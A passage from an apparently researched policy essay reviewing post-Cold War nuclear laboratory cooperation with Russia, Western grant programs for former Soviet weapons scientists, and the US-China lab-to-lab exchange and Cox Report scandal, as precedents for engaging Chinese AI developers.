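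Russia was also changing. Mikhailov, who had protected the program, resigned in 1998. Vladimir Putin took over the FSB the same year, and former FSB officers moved into senior posts at Minatom. Russian newspapers printed stories about American spies at the nuclear sites. Even Americans who had visited many times now waited six weeks for a visa.

Washington and Moscow tightened control at about the same time, so it is hard to say which did more harm. The best evidence that Washington did is an October 1999 agreement in which both governments accepted assurances for sites that Americans could not legally enter. Moscow probably would not have signed it if Russian hostility had made the work impossible, yet the Energy Department still refused to resume work at the six most important sites.

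Talmadge's other test case is the Russian Navy, which ran a separate program with the American laboratories through the Kurchatov Institute. The program stayed small, at about $13 million in 2000 and $9 million in 2001. The Russians refused to work with anyone except the original American team, and a US senator protected the laboratory that led the work. By January 2001, upgrades had begun at every naval site that held nuclear fuel and at 41 of 42 naval weapon sites. Government auditors found that Americans lacked access to 73 percent of the relevant buildings at the Russian weapons laboratories, 12 percent at civilian sites and 0 percent at naval fuel sites.

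The comparison is strong evidence against the idea that cooperation slowed because the easy jobs were finished. The navy's bases were sensitive too, and the laboratories had started with some of the hardest sites in 1994. The comparison is weaker evidence that scientific freedom made the difference. The navy had asked for help, had its own powerful admiral to deal with the FSB, and could decide for itself whom to admit. A program whose hosts willingly grant access is unlikely to have disputes about it, however its managers behave. Talmadge acknowledges several of these differences and says the shortage of public information makes any explanation partly speculative.

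Neither account supports leaving the scientists to work without government involvement. The program could not start until Watkins approved the physics work, and materials work had to wait two more years for Curtis's approval. Hecker said in 1996 that without Nunn–Lugar as a legal umbrella, people would have accused the laboratories of making policy. The National Academies' *Political Challenges to Cooperation on Nonproliferation* credits later progress to experienced teams, fairly stable budgets, and the commitment of Presidents Bush and Putin.

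### The end of the program

At a summit in Bratislava in February 2005, the two presidents promised to work more closely on nuclear security. Russia let the warhead exchange lapse that same year, and the other agreements ended over the next ten years.

Russia and the United States argued for years over liability, meaning who would pay if US-funded work caused an accident. In 1992, when it badly needed the help, Russia accepted terms that protected the Americans almost completely, but it resented those terms more as it recovered. In June 2013 it told Washington that it would not renew the agreement that contained them, and a narrower arrangement replaced it. That September the two governments signed a nuclear research agreement that could have covered new work between the laboratories, but they never used it.

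Russia's seizure of Crimea in early 2014 ended most of what remained of the laboratory cooperation. Hecker says that neither government would then authorize meetings between the two countries' weapons scientists or let them attend each other's conferences. Late that year, officials held a ceremony outside Sarov to mark the end of the materials agreement.

He adds that the governments no longer wanted the same things. Washington was willing to continue cooperating on security but withheld cooperation on science and nuclear energy, which it regarded as favors to Moscow. Moscow wanted to cooperate on science and energy, and had lost interest in American help securing its own sites. Khlopkov, who directs a research center in Moscow, lists the country's nuclear priorities as dealing with spent fuel, retired reactors and surplus weapons material, and helping countries that were buying their first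 Russian power plants. Few of these required an American laboratory. In 1994, by contrast, each side had wanted something only the other could supply. Hecker concedes that the cooperation had been fading for a decade before Crimea.

### Did it prevent a disaster?

Hecker's strongest claim is that none of the West's fears about the Russian complex came true. He says there was no disaster or serious nuclear accident, nobody stole or sold a weapon, and little material or know-how leaked.

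The claim about material is the least certain. Talmadge mentions several serious thefts at military and civilian sites in the early 1990s, and says that the navy also lost highly enriched uranium. There may have been others, because Russia could not say how much plutonium it had in 1991 and so cannot prove that only a little has gone missing since. The program was also slowest to improve accounting. In 1999 the US National Research Council found considerable progress in physical protection but little in accounting at almost all sites. The claim about weapons is easier to believe, because a missing warhead is much harder to overlook than a missing kilogram of material.

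Even if Hecker is right about what happened, the timing makes it hard to give the program most of the credit. Security was probably weakest from 1992 to 1994, when poverty was severe and the first American-funded sensors were just arriving. Ten years later, more than half of the nuclear material still lacked adequate protection. Something else must have protected it through the worst years, most likely the double fences around the closed cities and the loyalty of the people inside them.

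Some of the Americans doubted at the time that the risks were as large as feared. Hecker said in 1996 that he had always thought scientists were unlikely to move to Iraq or Iran, because they were patriots. Pilat called both the fear of emigration and the theft scenarios exaggerated. The Russians had also begun to improve security on their own. Chelyabinsk-70 started modernizing in 1993 on Minatom's orders, but it received no extra money and made slow progress.

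That shortage of money is part of the case for the program, because American contracts probably brought security work forward by years where managers knew what they needed but couldn't afford it. The contracts helped most clearly at the Kurchatov Institute, which kept bomb material in the middle of Moscow behind a fence that would not have stopped even an unskilled intruder. They also helped inside the closed cities, where fences kept strangers out but did not prevent employees from carrying material out. Regular contracts also gave underpaid specialists a reason to stay in their jobs, though nobody has measured how many would otherwise have left.

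Hecker credits Russians as well as Americans. He calls the nuclear experts themselves part of the first line of defense and says the danger could not have been managed without the institutes and their individual workers. The record supports giving the Russians more credit than he does, because their staff protected the complex largely by themselves until the mid-1990s. The program then lowered the risk at particular buildings, beginning with some of the most dangerous. No one can say whether a theft would have happened in one of those buildings without the program.

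## Western pay for former Soviet weapons scientists

Fences and sensors could protect plutonium but couldn't stop a scientist from selling what he knew, so Western donors ran separate programs to pay the scientists. These programs left better data than any of the earlier cases because researchers and auditors could count the grants and track the recipients.

### The fear of a brain drain

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that Iraq, Iran, North Korea or a terrorist group would hire some of its weapons scientists. Nobody knew how many had expertise to sell. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, gives an estimate of 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists at the time of the collapse.

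Bioweapons specialists caused particular concern. Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told Congress in 1992 that some had skills with no civilian use. *Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the bioweapons institute at Obolensk, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 and apparently got no answer. It also cites a New York Times report that Iran had offered such specialists up to $5,000 a month. Most refused, but Russian scientists said that at least five colleagues had gone to work in Iran.

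The mass exodus of scientists that many had predicted never came, partly because few Russians wanted to leave their families and friends to move abroad. But a scientist could still sell documents or give advice by e-mail from home, and a few people could do great harm. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) cited the case of Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave the Soviet Union secrets of the first American bomb.

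### Five programs

The main program was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. The US secretary of state, James Baker, discussed the idea with Viktor Mikhailov at Chelyabinsk-70 in February 1992, and the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed an agreement that November. Alessi and Lehman, who both served on the center's board, recount in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (1998) that translating the agreement into every official language of the European Union delayed it just long enough for it to get caught in President Yeltsin's quarrel with the Russian parliament, which refused to consider it. The founders sent staff to Moscow anyway to prepare projects in an office that the atomic ministry provided. After the quarrel ended in late 1993, the Russian government approved the center without parliament, and the board first met in March 1994.

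The money arrived slowly at first. State Department-funded projects employed 114 senior weapons scientists in 1994, 333 in 1995, and more than 6,800 in 1999. Other donors' projects reached additional people.

Ukraine did not want to depend on a center in Moscow, so it founded a similar one in Kyiv with the United States, Canada and Sweden. The US Energy Department started two programs of its own. Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP) paired former weapons institutes with American companies, hoping joint products would create permanent jobs. The Nuclear Cities Initiative tried to bring civilian work to the ten closed cities at the core of Russia's nuclear weapons complex.

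The financier George Soros moved faster than any government. In December 1992 he promised $100 million for a new International Science Foundation, which would pay scientists to do basic research whether or not they had weapons expertise. Its first program offered $500, about a year's salary, to anyone who had published three papers in recognized journals since 1988, had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992 and had not worked abroad for more than three months that year. Applicants promised to spend most of 1993 on research, but nobody checked whether they did. The foundation paid out within four months of announcing the program. It also gave the leaders of about 2,000 top teams $1,000 each to divide among their members. Soros later cut the foundation back. Gwynne reports in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that Soros had meant it as a stopgap and that the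 permanent donors he hoped for had not appeared.

| Program | Funders | Who could take part | Money | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISTC, Moscow, from 1994 | United States, European Union, Japan and others | Teams that included weapons scientists and had their government's approval | More than $850 million by 2010 | About 76,000 by 2011 |
| Science and Technology Center, Kyiv, from 1995 | United States, European Union, Canada and others | The same | $45 million for projects by March 2001 | Part of the 21,000 senior scientists that both centers had employed by 2001 |
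| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, from 1994 | US Energy Department | Teams with at least 60 percent weapons scientists; later also an American company | About $110 million by December 2000 | 16,770 by April 2007, on the department's count |
| Nuclear Cities Initiative, 1998–2006 | US Energy Department | Russia's closed nuclear cities | About $16 million by December 2000 | Did not pay scientists directly |
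| International Science Foundation, 1993–1997 | George Soros | For the $500 grant, basic scientists with three papers and a low income | Reportedly more than $250 million | More than 26,000 with the $500 grant |

### From proposal to bank account

A typical ISTC project began at an institute such as Arzamas-16, where scientists wrote a proposal that named everyone on the team and described their experience. The Russian government read the proposal first and, if it approved the work, certified which team members were weapons scientists. The donors could not independently check this certification. The ISTC then made sure the proposal had a proper work plan and sent it to the funding governments.

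In Washington, scientists from the national laboratories judged whether the research was worth doing and whether enough of the team had worked on weapons. Officials looked for conflicts with American policy, such as an institute's work with Iranians in sensitive fields. They also considered whether the results could help someone build a weapon. They rejected a proposal for a rocket designed to launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads. Many acceptable proposals received no funding. Before the March 2001 board meeting, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals, found that 92 met its criteria and funded 31.

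The funding members of the board made the final choice of projects together. In 1998 the average project received about $320,000 and lasted 30 months. Once the center's director had signed the project agreement, the team began work and filled in timesheets. The institute sent the center a financial report every quarter. After checking it, the center deposited each scientist's pay directly into their own bank account. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4 a day.

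This arrangement kept the money away from tax collectors and institute directors. Lev Ryabev, a retired deputy minister who had overseen Russia's nuclear weapons complex, told the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies that he liked the arrangement because it made scientists independent and self-reliant.

Staff from the centers visited each project at least once, compared the timesheets with the accounts and interviewed scientists in private. The institutes had 20 to 35 days' notice, which gave them time to hide problems. GAO examined 35 projects at nine institutes and found that the centers generally followed their own procedures. The most serious violation that officials in Kyiv had found involved a scientist who claimed pay for time he had spent in hospital and later returned the money.

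### Asking scientists about rogue states

In 2002 and 2003, Deborah Ball, an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes. They wanted to find out whether the grants made scientists less likely to work for a country such as Iran. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) reports that about a fifth would consider working in a "rogue" state.

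The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, gives more detail. Half of the respondents had received a Western grant, 12 percent had applied for one without success and 38 percent had never applied. Overall, 21 percent were willing to consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Among those with Western grants the figure was 12 percent, and among the rest it was 25 percent. (Two halves with those shares would average about 18.5 percent, so the figures must rest on slightly different counts.)

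Ball concluded that "the programs work", but her survey supports this less firmly than she put it. Scientists who win Western grants tend to have good records and foreign contacts, so they could probably find jobs in the West and would have had less reason to consider Iran even without the grant. Ball partly addressed this by comparing them with scientists who had won only Russian grants. The Western grantees were less willing to go, so skill at winning grants cannot explain the whole difference, though foreign contacts might. People who had taken American money may also have been reluctant to say in an American survey that they would work for Iran. The White House noted in a program assessment that Ball did the survey under contract to the State Department office that managed American policy at the two science centers, so her client had an interest in a favorable result.

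The survey's most important gap is that it missed the main designers of Russia's nuclear weapons. The atomic ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, although these had received a good deal of ISTC money. At Arzamas-16 alone, about 50 projects were paying some 1,200 scientists for roughly half their time in 1996. Among respondents, those who had done weapons-related research were neither more nor less willing to go than the others, which is weak evidence that the missing group would have answered similarly.

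Far fewer scientists would probably have moved than said they would consider it. Even if the grants caused the whole difference, about one in eight recipients was still open to an offer, and one or two defectors could be enough to matter.

### Following the $500 grants

In *Saving Soviet Science* (2011), the economist Ina Ganguli used a better method but studied a different outcome, estimating the effect of the Soros grants on scientists' careers. Recipients had published more than other scientists to begin with, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. She instead used the three-paper rule to find people who were nearly alike.

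Suppose two Moscow physicists of about the same age each had two papers from 1992 and one earlier paper, but only the first qualified for the grant because her earlier paper came out in 1988 and her colleague's in 1987. That difference in date has very little to do with their ability, so if the careers of many such pairs diverge after 1993, the grant is the likely reason. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

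Some qualified scientists never applied, and Ganguli had to reconstruct the publication lists from a database, which introduced errors. Crossing the line therefore raised a scientist's chance of getting a grant by only about 15 percentage points. Scientists just above the line published about 0.4 more papers each between 1994 and 1997 than those just below it. If the additional grants caused that entire difference, each grant must have added 0.4 ÷ 0.15, or more than two and a half papers.

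Her main calculation, which allows for trends on either side of the line, gives a smaller effect. Scientists who just missed the grant published an average of 1.7 papers in those four years, and receiving it added another 1.9. From 1998 to 2002, those who just missed averaged 1.9 papers, and the grant added 2.9. About half of those who just missed were still publishing in the later period, and the grant raised that share by 40 percentage points. As a check, she drew a similar line among scientists who all qualified and found no jump in publications there.

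The effect on staying in science came from scientists outside Moscow, who had fewer other sources of income. In Moscow, recipients who stayed in science were 32 percentage points less likely to publish from a foreign address, but the sample as a whole showed no significant effect on emigration. The team grants even seem to have helped some team leaders emigrate, probably by keeping them productive enough to get jobs abroad.

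Effects this large from a single payment of $500 are surprising, and dividing by 0.15 magnifies any error. In a more cautious comparison, everyone who just qualified published about 20 percent more papers a year than those who just missed, which Ganguli regards as a lower bound. The published version, *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), reports that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff and had lasting effects.

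The study is less informative about weapons, because the recipients were basic researchers and Ganguli could follow them only through their publications. A scientist who went to a secret laboratory in Tehran would have stopped publishing, and would look the same in her data as one who had opened a shop. But she shows that a small sum, paid quickly when salaries have collapsed, can keep people in their profession. Soros paid the money in 1993, while the ISTC was still waiting for permission to open.

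### What the auditors found

Auditors were hardest on IPP, the Energy Department's program with American companies. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) reviewed the payment records of 97 projects with 6,453 participants. It found that 54 percent of the participants had claimed no weapons experience, and that they had received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid. On one project to develop an accelerator, 66 of the 75 participants claimed none. About 15 percent of all participants were born in 1970 or later, too late to have contributed much to Soviet weapons. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes that GAO interviewed said the program, which was meant to contain Soviet weapons knowledge, helped them recruit and keep young scientists.

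Managers at Livermore replied that older scientists pass their expertise on to younger ones, so a young scientist at a weapons institute may also be a risk. Alessi and Lehman had defended the ISTC by arguing that weapons scientists who move into an unfamiliar field need colleagues who already know it. Both points are reasonable, but they would justify paying almost anyone at such an institute. Neither explains why 58 of the 97 projects broke the department's rule that 60 percent of a team must have worked on Soviet weapons.

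The 54 percent may be too high, however, because some people who claimed no weapons experience may have been hiding it. Participants described their own backgrounds, and three officials from the American national laboratories told GAO that Russian law made it illegal to ask about those backgrounds.

Critics also charged that American money went to institutes that worked with Iran, though the public evidence for this is thinner. An earlier GAO audit, from 1999, found that some scientists in the program were still assisting weapons programs in Russia and in other countries, according to a summary in Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* that does not name the others. Congress afterwards barred IPP from funding any institute or scientist that the energy secretary found to have had contacts about such weapons with a country of concern. The ISTC's American reviewers already tried to screen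 out institutes with sensitive Iranian ties, but they relied on what they happened to know about each institute.

In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on the State Department's projects worked on them for 100 days or less, and nearly half for 50 days or less. The donors could not see what the scientists did with the rest of the year. The agreements allowed scientists to keep working for their institutes, including on nuclear weapons in Russia, and auditors had no right to see records of that work. Officials at the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) said they had never intended to end weapons research in Russia, only to make selling knowledge abroad less tempting. The National Research Council found no evidence that ISTC money supported military work, and thought part-time grants were desirable because they encouraged openness.

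This answers the claim that Western donors were paying for Russian weapons directly. But a grant that covers half of a scientist's income still makes it easier for a weapons institute to keep him, because the institute has to pay only the other half. American reviewers knew this, and considered whether each proposal would sustain an institute that might otherwise have shrunk.

The programs did worst at creating lasting civilian jobs. The Energy Department claimed 2,790 such jobs for IPP, based on unverified reports from companies and institutes. Officials at one institute credited with 350 jobs told GAO that only 160 people had worked, most of them part-time. The National Research Council had foreseen the difficulty in 1996. Russian industry was too poor to buy new technology, and many scientists expected customers to want whatever they had made. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation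 Studies concedes that the programs may not have created many civilian jobs, but credits them with easing the nuclear workers' poverty and introducing them to Western business methods.

IPP was also slow and expensive to run. The 1999 audit found that IPP had spent 63 percent of its money in the United States, and the department then limited the American laboratories to 35 percent of each project's funding. Scientists told GAO in 2007 that they regularly waited three months to a year for their pay. That September, the program had about $30 million unspent, more than Congress had given it for the year.

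### Biological weapons scientists

The Soviet biological weapons program employed about 70,000 scientists and technicians, according to Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organization where more than half of them worked. Yeltsin admitted in April 1992 that the program existed and ordered it to end. Budgets then collapsed, and by 1996 the institute at Obolensk had lost 54 percent of its staff.

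The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) began with nuclear and missile experts and was slow to reach biological weapons scientists. In 1996 only 4 percent of its projects involved them, and by early 1999 they made up 1,055 of 17,800 grant recipients. Donors were cautious because research on a dangerous microbe can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and outsiders often can't tell which one the researchers intend to make.

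Some conservative members of Congress thought that joint research on dangerous diseases would help Russia keep its weapons teams together. Anne Harrington, who coordinated this work at the State Department, replied that Russia would study these microbes anyway, and that it was better for Americans to know the leading specialists and steer them towards peaceful work. One clear gain was that the projects had brought American scientists into laboratories that had once been top secret.

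Every ISTC proposal needed the Russian government's approval, and by 2001 four biological institutes under the Defense Ministry had never submitted one. GAO considered this a potential concern because Russia's intentions for the biological weapons capability it had inherited were still unclear. A voluntary program can reach only the institutes that the host government is willing to open, and a government with something to hide will keep the most important ones closed.

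### Why Russia left

As its economy recovered, Russia lost interest in Western pay for its weapons scientists. The agreement behind the Nuclear Cities Initiative expired in 2006, and the United States and Russia did not renew it. A senior official of the Russian atomic agency told GAO in 2007 that IPP was no longer relevant, because Russia's economy was strong and its scientists no longer posed a risk. In August 2010 President Dmitri Medvedev announced that Russia would leave the ISTC, and it left in 2015.

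Russia had always provided the center's building and local staff, left its grants untaxed and let foreigners visit Russian institutes. In 1996 some officials and institute directors were already complaining that foreigners used such programs to steal Russia's best ideas and people. The grants were worth these drawbacks while the state could not pay its scientists. By 2010 science budgets had risen and most of the Soviet-era weapons scientists had retired or died, so Russia was accepting the drawbacks for money it no longer needed. The grants had given donors influence only while the institutes were poor, and China's leading AI developers are hardly poor.

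WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* adds a commercial reason. Rosatom, the former atomic ministry, had become a state corporation in 2007 and sold reactors in competition with companies from the countries that funded the ISTC. It was also responsible for coordinating Russia's part in the center and had come to see the job as a burden.

Many Russian scientists wanted to stay in the center, but they could no longer do what Topchiev had done in 1958 or Velikhov in 1986. In 1986 half the members of the Politburo had trained and worked as scientists or engineers. By 2010 veterans of the security services held much of the power, and they worried that the center exposed Russia to espionage.

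The US government was slower to decide that the work was finished. The State Department had begun to identify institutes that could manage without its help, but in 2007 the Energy Department was still funding 35 projects at 17 of those institutes. The Energy Department had set no criteria for ending its aid, and had extended its Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention program to scientists in Iraq and Libya.

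## The US–Chinese nuclear laboratory program and the Cox Report

China's nuclear weapons scientists wanted to learn how the Americans ran their laboratories, and they began visiting before the two countries had full diplomatic relations. They never depended on Western money. Their contact with Los Alamos lasted about twenty years and ended in a spying scandal. That exchange is the closest precedent for contact with Chinese AI developers, because it involved the same two governments at a time when the Chinese side was growing stronger.

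Hecker wrote the fullest history. He directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, helped start the program and has a stake in its reputation. Prindle's *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) is a useful check on his account. She managed the China projects at the Sandia laboratory and wrote before the scandal, so her account is not a response to it.

### A go-between from Shanghai

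In July 1978 Harold Agnew, then director of Los Alamos, hosted twelve Chinese scientists. One of them, the nuclear physicist Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai, spoke about the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword. Yang had been friends with Ray Nix of Los Alamos since both were young researchers in Copenhagen. Few people, even in China, knew that he was also close to the founders of China's bomb program. For the next sixteen years he carried most of the invitations between the two weapons communities.

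At a Washington banquet in January 1979, a Chinese physicist whom Agnew knew as K.C. Wang asked him about his interests. Agnew said "defense science", unaware that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. Agnew was then invited to China. He had by then left Los Alamos for a private company, and he agreed to a further trip only if he could see Lop Nur, the nuclear test site in northwestern China. Yang arranged it, and Agnew became the site's first Western visitor. Hecker is inconsistent about the date, first describing the visit as part of a 1980 trip and later placing it in 1982. Agnew may have lectured at Fudan in 1980 and seen Lop Nur on a later trip.

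Agnew walked through the tunnels, told his hosts he was interested in geology, and took home pieces of drilled rock. Los Alamos analyzed the rock, which could help it estimate the size of Chinese tests from their seismic signals. His hosts asked many questions about the American program, and he says he told them very little.

The Chinese also asked for help with coded locks, known as permissive action links. Agnew took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused it, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help. The request came about a decade before the refusal in the 1990s, which Jeffrey Ding attributes to the lack of technical cooperation between the two sides. China never received the locks from the United States, though Hecker and his colleagues guessed in 1994 that Russia might have helped instead.

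Meanwhile, scientists with no connection to weapons were meeting more often. In October 1981 Louis Rosen, who ran a large particle accelerator at Los Alamos, toured China for four weeks. Vice Premier Fang Yi asked him how China could catch up with Western science. Rosen advised sending hundreds of the best young scientists abroad every year, for at least a year each, to learn how good laboratories work. Fang asked whether Los Alamos would take some. Rosen persuaded the US government to agree, and Chinese physicists came to work at the accelerator, which did unclassified research. From 1984 American laboratories also trained Chinese specialists to measure and account for nuclear material.

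Yang brought five weapons scientists to Los Alamos in June 1988, including Yu Min, the main designer of China's hydrogen bomb. Two years later, five Americans visited Lop Nur and several other weapons sites. Only John Hopkins, who led the Los Alamos weapons program, and his wife Adele, a chemist, were full-fledged weapons scientists. The other three worked in or with foreign intelligence analysis, and Hecker says the Chinese knew this. The hosts may have expected to learn more from the visit than the Americans would.

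### "No mixing"

In February 1994 Yang brought a more senior group to the three American weapons laboratories. It included General Qian Shaojun, of the military commission that oversaw the weapons program, and Hu Side, who soon became director of the China Academy of Engineering Physics. The academy designs China's nuclear weapons and has its main site at Mianyang, in the southwestern province of Sichuan. The visitors asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the American visit to Lop Nur, but the Energy Department refused.

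Hecker made his first trip to China the following month. After what he had seen in Russia, he wanted to know whether China's nuclear material was also poorly protected. He found no turmoil like Russia's, but safety and security practices at a civilian nuclear institute near Beijing were lax or missing. He and his colleagues concluded from their conversations that China had designed its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, a basic safeguard that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if an accident sets off the conventional explosive at one point.

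On 22 May Yang sent Hecker a fax with advice about his next visit. Hecker could work directly with Hu and the academy if he came as a scientist, but would have to deal with the military commission in Beijing if he came as an official. Yang added "no mixing". Hecker found that the academy did operate this way. Its director could approve foreign visits and joint work himself, as long as they complied with Chinese law, but he needed permission from above once foreign officials were involved.

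The American laboratories had less freedom. In late July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, authorized contact with China's weapons scientists in a letter to the Energy Department. Prindle dates the program from this letter. Hecker objects that the letter followed more than ten years of visits, and that he had already made the case to Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy who had also backed the Russian program. The visits made the program possible, but the letter confined its early work to arms control and nonproliferation and left other subjects to later decisions.

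Hecker returned in October with four colleagues and spent part of the trip at Mianyang. He found the Chinese scientists candid, even about the 1989 suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests. They drew up a list of eight subjects for joint work, most of them in basic science and technology, such as lasers, shock waves and computational physics. They also said China needed a few more nuclear tests to make its weapons safer before it signed a test ban.

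On 7 October, during the week of the visit, China exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur. Hecker did not know at the time. According to a history of the Chinese tests by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites, the explosion demonstrated the principles of a more advanced generation of warheads. A later test, in July 1996, involved a safer explosive, so what the hosts had said about safety was partly true. But they had left out a great deal, which Hecker did not learn in a week of friendly conversation.

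### A small program with many supervisors

In January 1995 the directors of the American laboratories formally proposed cooperation, and the Chinese academy accepted. Officials from six US bodies oversaw the American side: the State, Energy and Defense Departments, the National Security Council, the White House science office and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They had to approve every subject for discussion.

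Marco Di Capua, a physicist who handled Chinese affairs at the Livermore laboratory, gives the best description of the controls in his chapter of *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). The United States and China each covered their own costs. At its peak, the program paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of the three laboratories. By then, the program with Russia was spending tens of millions of dollars a year.

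Counterintelligence staff checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors. The visitors could not enter areas where classified work took place, except for the director's office, which protocol required them to visit. Americans going to China attended a briefing before they left and a debriefing when they returned. In China they traveled as a group, brought their own interpreters, arranged their own hotels and spoke English even if they knew Chinese. These precautions were sensible around weapons scientists, but they made it hard to have the informal conversations from which the Russian program had grown.

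Workshops began in 1996. At one in Beijing in August 1997, Americans explained how their weapons scientists help the government decide which nuclear goods a country should not export. Eighteen people from Mianyang traveled 28 hours to attend. China issued new export rules that week. A representative of the academy said the academy should have a similar role, because its scientists knew the critical technologies and the government "has to listen to us". The American embassy called the workshop its only access to the military side of China's nuclear complex.

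Other proposals failed. In 1996 the Americans suggested that both countries analyze the seismic signals from mining blasts, which would help monitors tell such blasts apart from nuclear tests. The academy said this was outside its field. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests feared that the data would help outsiders work out the size of past explosions. This fear was reasonable, given the long dispute over Soviet yields.

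By June 1998 the two sides had drafted a shared glossary of terms for protecting nuclear material, and the Chinese scientists were still reviewing it. When the Russian program was about as old, it had already installed working sensors around bomb material.

The laboratories' main achievement was a security system they demonstrated that summer at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute outside Beijing. Hecker dates the demonstration to June and Di Capua to 21 July, while Prindle expected it in July. The Chinese supplied a vault-like room, nuclear material and instruments to measure it, and the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. The system did not protect a weapons site. It was meant to show officials and plant managers how such equipment worked together. The two sides also published a short technical guide in Chinese and English.

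Hecker blames the slow progress mainly on Washington. The State Department cut the basic science that the academy wanted most, the Energy Department brought in more laboratories, and Los Alamos lost touch with the weapons designers it had met in 1994. Prindle's account shows that China set limits too. A senior manager at the academy told the Americans in May 1998 that the academy could work only on protecting material inside China, and the military commission had not yet allowed the test institute to take part. Neither government felt the urgency that Russia's collapse had created in 1992.

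The program was beginning to speed up in late 1998, when its joint steering committee chose several new projects. These included seismic monitoring with the test institute that had refused it two years earlier, and the use of one of the demonstrated techniques at a Chinese fuel factory.

### The scandal

In June 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories.

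It did so because a Chinese informant had approached the CIA in 1995 and handed over a secret Chinese document. The document contained information about American warheads, including the W-88, which sits on submarine-launched missiles. The committee finished its classified report in January 1999 and published a censored version on 25 May. By one count, only 35 of the report's 900 pages dealt with nuclear weapons, but those pages drew much of the attention. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on every warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles.

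The story was already public by then, because the New York Times had reported on 6 March 1999 that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist at the laboratory. Nine months later prosecutors charged him with moving large amounts of restricted data to a poorly secured computer. They did not charge him with giving anything to China, yet a judge kept him in solitary confinement without bail. Lee eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted data, and the judge apologized to him. The Times later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker thinks "mishandling" is too mild a word for Lee's security violations, which went on for years.

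The Cox committee also attacked the laboratory exchanges directly, in a passage reproduced in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua 1999). The committee wrote that senior managers from the Chinese academy had visited American laboratories at least twice to "acquire information and collect intelligence", and that the visits helped China identify American weapons scientists to target. It also accused Chinese scientists of misleading the United States about their aims and technical progress, and complained that the US government had never properly weighed the risks of the exchanges against their benefits.

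### What China took, and how

In April 1999, a panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah, reporting to the Director of Central Intelligence, concluded that China had obtained classified US nuclear weapons information by spying and that this had probably sped up its weapons development. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. Whether any of the information came through the laboratory exchanges is a separate question.

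| Alleged loss | What the public evidence supports | Known link to the exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Information on the W-88 | The Jeremiah panel judged that China had obtained at least basic design information | None; nobody has publicly established the source |
| Information on other warheads | The panel accepted that China had information on several, but the published Cox Report gives few details | None |
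| Computer codes that Lee moved | He put them on an unsecured system; no public evidence that China received them | None |
| Secrets gathered during laboratory visits | The published report gives no example | This is the allegation itself |

The workshops cannot have been the source of the information in the Chinese document, because the CIA received it in 1995 and the workshops began in 1996. The dates do not rule out the earlier visits as a source. American intelligence agencies listed contact with foreign scientists among the possible sources of China's progress, alongside spying, publications, press leaks, declassified papers and China's own research. They said that they could not determine how much each had contributed.

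Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who had long worked with Chinese colleagues, wrote the chapter on nuclear weapons in Johnston and colleagues. He points out that many people outside the laboratories had information about the W-88, including Defense Department staff and contractors, so even if the secret came from an American source, it need not have come from Los Alamos. He also notes that the committee wrongly claimed the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation.

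Panofsky also argued that the losses did little harm. The W-88 was an old design, China had only about twenty missiles that could reach the United States, and it could not field a new warhead without nuclear tests, which it had promised to stop. The argument about testing looks weaker now. If Zhang is right, China had already proved smaller and lighter designs in its tests between 1992 and 1996, before the test ban. Hecker agrees with the Jeremiah panel that stolen information probably influenced Chinese designs, and says that nobody can tell from public sources how much it helped.

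Di Capua says that the program's discussions never came close to anything that could have helped China's weapons. He also describes the program's controls to rebut the committee's suggestion that the contact was uncontrolled. He was defending his own program, but the committee published nothing that contradicts him on either point.

The committee's charge about targeting is harder to dismiss. Di Capua himself lists targeting among the risks that the organizers recognized at the start. Keeping visitors away from classified work does not stop them from learning who works on what, or who seems unhappy in his job. The charge that Chinese scientists had been misleading also has some merit, given what the academy was doing at Lop Nur while it hosted Hecker. These are reasons to run an exchange carefully, but they do not show that this one leaked secrets, and in the quarter century since, nobody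 has publicly proved that it did.

### What each side learned

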